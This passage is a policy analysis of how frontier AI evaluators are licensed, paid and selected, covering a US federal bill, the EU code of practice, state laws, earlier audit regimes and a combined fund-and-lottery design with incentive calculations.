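Under the federal bill, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. Losing the licence would be a serious loss for an IVO whose whole business is assessing AI developers, and the government could revoke the licence without waiting for a disaster.

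The exception may also encourage IVOs to over-report weaknesses, because an IVO that lists every conceivable one is well protected if any later proves serious. Rating agencies seem to have responded similarly when the Dodd-Frank Act increased their liability, by issuing more false warnings. Regulators who received forty recommendations every six months might struggle to tell which ones the IVO actually thought necessary.

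The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that knowingly passed a dangerous model could not be sued for property damage, even if a resulting cyberattack caused billions of dollars' worth. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything in a report, but its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply only to developers. An IVO that broke the rule could lose its licence and perhaps be prosecuted under other laws.

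Immunity removes less deterrence than it appears to, because a small assessor could pay only a fraction of the damages from a catastrophe, and compensation can take years. The women with PIP implants waited more than a decade for final awards. Immunity might also persuade capable organisations to do work they would otherwise refuse. But with immunity, an IVO would have almost no incentive to keep its standards high except the threat of losing its licence. If only three or four organisations had licences, revoking one would be awkward, because the officials making that decision would also have to find enough assessors for every very large developer.

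The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report to Congress each year on how many independent verification organisations existed, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were from the AI industry. It could recommend changes but not make them.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model in addition to the company's own tests.

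A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. It can do so if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer that uses either exception must justify it to the Commission's AI Office.

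The second exception is understandable while evaluators are so scarce, but the developer can strongly influence whether it applies. Few good evaluators will respond to an invitation that offers little time, little access and strict limits on publication. The code calls for appropriate access but does not specify what that means in practice, so a developer could make an unattractive offer and then report that nobody suitable had accepted.

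Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The fines are for breaking the AI Act itself, so a developer that has not signed the code can try to show that it complies in another way. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. If it appoints experts, they would be the only testers under these rules whom the developer clearly had no part in choosing.

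### State licences and a voluntary standard

California has taken a milder approach, certifying verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An organisation can be designated as an independent verification organisation if it demonstrates expertise, independence and documented methods to the state's Government Operations Agency. Sen. McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, describes the framework as voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Designation may help customers and insurers tell serious verifiers from poor ones, but a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to seek verification.

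Connecticut's pilot programme, passed in May 2026, allows the state to approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Kalkar and colleagues report that a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. That should increase demand for verification, but it also makes a favourable verdict more valuable, which gives companies more reason to look for a lenient verifier. Whether five competing verifiers would be better than one depends largely on who assigns them to companies.

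The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations, but developers are free to ignore it. Evaluators can still cite it in negotiations, and readers can use it to see how far an arrangement fell short.

An auditing standard could gain legal force indirectly. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the federal bill would have the under secretary consider best practices when setting minimum requirements for independent verification organisations (IVOs). No settled standards for auditing frontier developers exist yet, so the organisations that write the first ones may decide much of what these phrases mean. Developers will also want to help write them.

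Kalkar and colleagues object to the whole direction of this legislation. Most of it concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models, while hospitals, employers and public agencies need to know how a particular system performs in their own setting. They argue that a verdict should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. This is also a problem for annual audits, since a developer may release several models between reports. Focusing on catastrophic risks limits the work to a handful of companies, which helps while evaluators are scarce. But it also means that the first AI audit laws to produce much evidence had a different focus.

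### Earlier audit laws in practice

Nobody has yet completed an audit under the Illinois act, and no federal IVO exists. The texts set out who would hold which powers, but only experience can show whether auditors find faults, companies cooperate and officials act on what they read.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. City rules disqualify auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races, but the law doesn't set a result that the tool must achieve to pass.

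For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company with no published audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. An employer that disliked its audit results could also easily avoid publishing them by deciding that its tool was exempt.

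New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. One reason for so few complaints may be that the city's hotline misdirected callers. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools did not reach the right place. Job applicants also have little chance of knowing that a tool rejected them unfairly.

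The Illinois act covers large developers based on their revenue and computing power, which leaves them less room to decide that they are exempt, and the state will publish a list of those that have registered. But the act also depends on a public office to notice a poor audit and decide to pursue it.

Legal rights to information can also fail in practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency did not provide it in a complete, credible and timely form, which impeded later audits. Neither the agency nor its supplier had chosen the auditor general, a public official, but this independence was evidently not enough when the agency could not, or did not, produce the records.

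The closest precedent for auditing frontier developers is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Its rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must not have provided the platform with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide them in the 12 months after. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests rotation for AI evaluators. However, the platform still selects the auditor, so an auditor that displeases it could lose years of fees.

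Large accounting and consulting firms wrote most of the first round of reports, which platforms published in late 2024. Several reports found that a platform had failed to meet particular duties. In a 2025 review, the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel found the reports weakest on systemic risks, such as a platform's effects on elections or on children's health. Some auditors declined to judge whether platforms had met certain duties because the Commission was already investigating the same question.

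Auditors may be this cautious because they fear losing a client, or because the task is difficult. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but there is no accepted way to measure whether it has done enough about its effects on an election. The Illinois auditor would mostly answer questions of the easier kind, whereas a federal IVO would have to answer the harder ones every six months, about a company that could hire a different IVO for the next report.

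## Proposed ways to pay and select AI evaluators

Most AI audit laws let a developer replace its evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to avoid a harsh report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's two new laws on AI auditors, has raised this conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The five main proposals to reduce this conflict differ in who pays the evaluator, who selects it and what it risks by being too lenient.

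| Design | Who pays? | Who selects? | What secures access? | What does a lax evaluator risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional rules | Developer | Developer | A contract on standard terms | Its accreditation |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | The contract and the licensing rules | Its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | The insurer's power to refuse cover or charge more | The insurer's business; the insurer pays the claims |
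| Fee pool | A fund that developers pay into | The fund | The fund's rules, or a law | Its place on the fund's list |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The law | The law, or an agreement | Public criticism |

### Developers pay, under professional rules

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper from Brundage's institute AVERI, proposes treating AI auditors much like accountants. The developer would hire and pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and the auditor could not rely too heavily on one client. Other professions often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that either figure would work for AI auditing. An auditor with equal-sized clients needs at least seven to stay under 15%. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so an auditor that specialized in them would exceed the limit even if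 it audited them all, while a large consulting firm would meet it easily.

Lead auditors would be barred from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and public registers would list auditors' financial ties. People who had recently left a developer would face a cooling-off period, though they might still do narrow technical work as subcontractors. Standard contracts would set the auditor's access and reporting duties, so a developer could not seek out an auditor willing to accept less access or weaker duties.

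The paper also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit could have found. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor could catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence, selective reporting of results, policies that staff ignore | $1 million or more |
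| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. They considered levels 3 and 4 out of reach at the time. At level 2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's own tests. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. An oversight body modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would sometimes have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

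This design could start soon. Companies already show secrets to accountants and prospective buyers under strict terms, and large professional firms could supply staff to a field that has perhaps a few hundred full-time specialists. Lamoreaux's study of foreign auditors supports the design's use of inspections, since auditors whom the American board could inspect reported more problems, but it provides little evidence about registers or cooling-off periods.

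The main objection to having developers pay their auditors is that a developer can still decline to rehire a strict one. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, although they did not recommend one. They also rule out payment by the audited company at levels 3 and 4, so they allow it only for audits that are not expected to catch a company determined to deceive. That may be a reasonable compromise for the next year or two, but a company with something to hide has the most reason to hire a compliant auditor.

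Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, though not every author endorsed every claim. The AI Underwriting Company also helps fund AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

### Licensed verifiers compete for developers

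Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments decide what AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to work out how. Every company covered would have to hire one licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulator could write detailed rules, monitor the company and fine it. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely.

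The case for a market of private regulators is that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and the private bodies that write industry standards lack public accountability. Hadfield and Clark point out that the main international standard for managing AI requires businesses to set their own objectives but leaves the technical detail to them. They paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them. A market of private regulators would give investors a reason to fund better testing methods, while elected governments would still decide how safe AI must be.

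Other versions are voluntary. Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, proposed protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if the developers met the standards of a licensed private body, as *Liability for misuse of models* explains. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, describes a "gold standard" seal for developers that pass. A state could also reward them with legal protection. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman expect insurers to charge verified developers less and government buyers to prefer them.

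The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks the verifiers would compete on speed and price and do no more than the rules require. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares them to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval. Any penalty for a bad rating came years later, while an agency that refused to take part lost business immediately. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests.

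Fathom replies that the government can withdraw a lax verifier's licence. Hadfield and Freedman would let the government do this if a verifier lost its independence, misled officials about its plans or fell behind the technology. Fathom has also partly conceded the point about competition. In June 2026, before Scholl's article, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argued that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

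The threat of losing a licence works only if officials can tell that a verifier is lax. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, which the government would guarantee by checking outcomes. This is plausible for self-driving cars, because crashes are common enough to show within months which verifiers' clients are unsafe. Officials cannot count catastrophes caused by frontier models in the same way, so they would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead. But the main argument for private verifiers was that officials lack the expertise to do this. New York's garages show that inspections can become lax when customers choose their inspector and the state catches too few of the lenient ones.

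Legal protection for verified developers would make this worse by making a lenient certificate more valuable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Licensed verifiers seem better suited to frequent, measurable harms than to the dangers that most frontier evaluations address.

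### Insurers hire the testers

Early boiler insurers inspected carefully because they would have to pay for any explosion. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes using this incentive by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer with its own staff or hire an outside evaluator. It could charge more if the developer was hard to examine, and could require the developer to fix particular faults to stay covered. Policies would last a year, and a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

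The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires it to judge an AI model. Developers would choose their insurers, but an insurer that won business by overlooking risks would pay for them in claims. Weil's examples include Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and the institute that US car insurers fund to rate vehicle safety.

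Insurers may struggle to see the risks they are covering. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they cannot tell which models their customers use or whether the safety measures customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what customers report. Weil replies that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, not an exact probability, and that they covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses.

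Losses too large for an insurer to pay are harder to deal with. Suppose a $5 million evaluation would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%, reducing expected damage by $500 million a year. If the insurer's policy pays at most $5 billion, the evaluation would save the insurer only $2.5 million a year, so the insurer would do better to skip it.

Several proposals would put more money at stake:

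- Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe. If six developers together stood behind $30 billion of damage, the same evaluation would save them $15 million a year and be worth buying. It would also give them a reason to watch one another, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues.
- Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose an insurer that the developers would own jointly. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for safety research.
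- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors hand over money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The money is already there when victims need it, but only up to the size of the bond.
- Trout (2024) proposes a government programme that would charge developers an indemnity fee for each large training run, based mainly on computing power. Such a fee is hard to dodge, but it would do little to reward a developer for passing a good test unless it also depended on test results.

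Writing for the Institute for Law and AI, Trout also argues more broadly that an insurer covering most frontier developers might pay for safety research because it would benefit when any of them became safer. Similarly, a homeowner has little reason to pay for the protection that fireproofing gives the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from it. Trout and Dattani work at the AI Underwriting Company, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

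Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, and that an insurer would have no more at stake in those risks than a hired auditor. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and wants public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. Weil also argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and extreme losses. This argument is convincing for containment and protection against theft, but less so for testing whether a model can help someone make a pandemic virus, because an insurer could go years without a claim that such a test would have prevented.

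### A fund chooses and pays the evaluator

In a 2025 plan published by Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose ending the commercial tie between developer and evaluator. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest companies. Contributions would therefore grow with the industry.

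The fund would set minimum requirements for evaluators, such as a record of red teaming and good internal security. It would rotate them after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and be able to sanction companies that retaliated. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society.

At least one developer supports something similar. Anthropic (2026) recommended pooled or government funding in its *Advanced AI Framework* and suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, especially when the stakes were high. Anthropic itself nevertheless chose and paid Faculty a few months later.

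The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this design, but research grants funded its pool, so it did not show how a fund would work if the companies being tested paid for it.

A fund could itself become dependent on developers, even if the evaluators it pays no longer are. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. If developers could stop contributing, the fund's managers would have a reason to drop an evaluator who upset several developers. An independent administrator helps with this, as when the nonprofit Meridian Institute originally ran the Forum's AI Safety Fund, but it would still need developers to contribute each year.

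A compulsory levy, like the fees that US drug companies pay their regulator, would solve more of the problem. But drug companies also negotiate their review deadlines, and a law creating an AI levy should keep developers out of decisions about how long an evaluation may take.

Scholl's worry about innovation also applies here, because an evaluator that gets work by lot has less reason to improve. Ratings could restore some of the incentive. Suppose four evaluators qualify, and the two with the best ratings get two tickets each in the draw while the others get one. Each of the top two then has a one-in-three chance of getting a given assignment, and each of the others has a one-in-six chance. Evaluators would compete to impress the rater and would gain nothing by pleasing developers. The rater would have considerable power, and would need to publish the reasons for its ratings so that it could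 not quietly punish harsh evaluators.

### A government institute does the testing

A public institute doesn't need clients. Anthropic's framework describes a government agency that can do the whole job as the ideal, and says it could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. Under one of its enforcement options, if a developer's evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, the agency could fine the developer or block it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. This would penalize the developer for poor access, whereas under today's contracts poor access mainly weakens the evaluator's report.

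Government testers also face pressures, such as the outside interference that FAA employees complained about. A single powerful AI agency would attract lobbying from AI companies and from every profession that AI threatens. Congress may also underfund it. The bureau that enforces US export controls on AI chips was still short of funds and using outdated computer systems in early 2025, even though both parties supported its mission.

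One reply is Anthropic's suggestion that the agency could be restricted to a short list of violations and might have to ask a court to impose any penalty. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it wouldn't protect testers from a government that wanted a model released quickly. A fixed multi-year budget and a duty to publish would protect testers better.

Pay is also a problem, because the people an institute needs could earn far more at the companies it tests. Brundage and colleagues point to hybrid bodies such as the US accounting board, which has official powers but can pay more than the civil service. The British institute has nevertheless hired more than 100 technical staff, so a government can build a capable team if it makes this a priority. It is less clear that such a team could test every important model thoroughly. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi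 and colleagues looked at nine auditing regimes in other industries to help governments decide whether to evaluate AI themselves, support private auditors or do both. Doing both would let a small institute concentrate on work that needs secret information and on checking the private evaluators.

### One combined design, with numbers

These designs can be combined. Suppose a law requires six developers to pay into a fund, which commissions one thorough assessment of each developer every year. The fund pays a fixed $5 million per assessment and chooses qualified evaluators by lottery. It also back-checks one assessment in five, chosen at random, at $1 million per back-check. This adds an average of $200,000, or 4%, to the cost of each assessment.

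The whole scheme would cost $31.2 million a year. The contributions Koivula and Tlaie suggest would raise at least $60 million from six large companies. Each assessment would cost $5 million, which is roughly in the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for their two highest levels.

The table below applies the honesty condition, p × L > R, to this scheme. In the earlier example, a developer paid its evaluator $5 million a year for ten years. Suppose six evaluators qualify for the fund, so that each can expect one assessment a year and the same income as the evaluator in that example.

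| | Developer hires the evaluator | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| R: work lost by reporting a fault | $30.7 million | $0 |
| p: chance that a false pass is exposed | 5% | 14.5% |
| L: cost of exposure | Must exceed $614 million for honesty to pay | $30.7 million |
| Private reward that would make a false pass worthwhile | None needed | About $4.5 million |

Assigning evaluators by lot removes R, because a harsh report doesn't affect who gets the next assignment. The back-check costs a fifth as much as the assessment and can't repeat everything, so the table assumes it exposes a false pass half the time. That adds a 10% chance of exposure to the original 5%, for a total of 14.5% after allowing for overlap. An evaluator caught giving a false pass loses its place in the pool, which is worth $5 million a year for ten years, or $30.7 million in present value.

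A developer could still offer a private reward, such as a consulting contract or jobs for the evaluator's staff. The reward would have to be worth more than about $4.5 million to outweigh the risk of exposure, whereas $1.5 million would be enough without back-checks. The rules on consulting and cooling-off periods in *Frontier AI Auditing* would make such rewards harder to arrange, so those rules are more useful here than when the developer also controls the next contract.

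The fixed fee needs to be generous, because an evaluator whose fee barely covered the work would have almost nothing to lose if it were removed from the pool. If an evaluator cares only about profit and keeps 20% of the fee as profit, its place in the pool is worth $6.1 million, and a private reward of about $900,000 would be enough to tempt it.

More back-checks would be a good use of money. Checking every assessment would add 20% to the cost instead of 4%, or another $4.8 million a year for all six developers. The chance of exposing a false pass would rise to 52.5%, and a developer would have to offer more than $16 million for one. Back-checks are also this scheme's main way to catch an evaluator that didn't work very hard, since the fee is the same whatever it finds.

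### Where the combined design could fail

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a body of certified assessors does not yet exist and will take years to build. Even if only three evaluators are good enough to join the pool, choosing among them by lot still keeps R at zero, provided that the developer can't veto any of them. A pool that small does more harm to the other two terms.

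With three evaluators for six developers, each evaluator would do two assessments a year, so its place in the pool would be worth about $61 million. The fund would be reluctant to expel one, because the other two would each have to take on 50% more work. If evaluators thought the fund would carry out only one expulsion in three, L would be only about $20 million, and a reward of about $3 million would be enough to make a false pass worthwhile. Fines or a short suspension would be easier to impose but weaker deterrents.

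Back-checks would become less reliable too. If three evaluators check one another, an evaluator that criticises another's work has an even chance of having its own work checked next by the one it criticised, so each may go easy on the others. A government institute, which would not be competing with the evaluators for work, could do the back-checks instead. If one in five evaluations were back-checked, there would be only about one back-check a year, which even a small institute could manage.

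Secrecy makes the shortage of evaluators worse. Suppose evaluators could not work inside two developers at once, a rule that Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, and also had to wait a year before moving to a rival. With one-year assignments, each evaluator would be idle half the time, and six developers would need twelve evaluators. With three-year assignments, they would need only eight. Longer assignments also give evaluators time to learn a developer's systems. R stays at zero if the developer can't end the assignment early and the evaluator's next assignment is also chosen by lot.

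The drawback is that three years is long enough for evaluators to become friendly with the developer's staff. Changing the lead evaluator partway through might help, as rotating audit partners seems to have done in China. The fund would also have to rule on security objections itself, using published criteria, because a developer that could reject two of three evaluators as security risks would in effect choose the third.

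The hardest problem is that many results have no agreed true value. Suppose two honest evaluators would disagree 30% of the time about whether a developer's remaining risk is acceptable. If the fund expelled an evaluator whenever a back-check reached a different verdict, an honest evaluator would face a 6% chance of expulsion with each assessment, at an expected cost of $1.8 million. The evaluator would be safer guessing the checker's verdict than reporting its own view. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that methods for evaluating AI are changing more slowly than AI itself, so the checker may be no closer to the truth.

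The fund should therefore penalize an evaluator only for failures that a second evaluator can establish as fact, such as skipped tests, altered records or results left out of the report. If the two evaluators disagree on a matter of judgement, the fund could publish both opinions, as long as the second evaluator formed its opinion before seeing the first evaluator's.

A lenient opinion is almost impossible to prove false, so p is close to zero for judgements. No realistic penalty can make up for that, so an evaluator has a financial reason to judge honestly only if R is also close to zero. Random assignment therefore matters most for verdicts on whether a model is safe enough to release, which back-checks can do least to protect.
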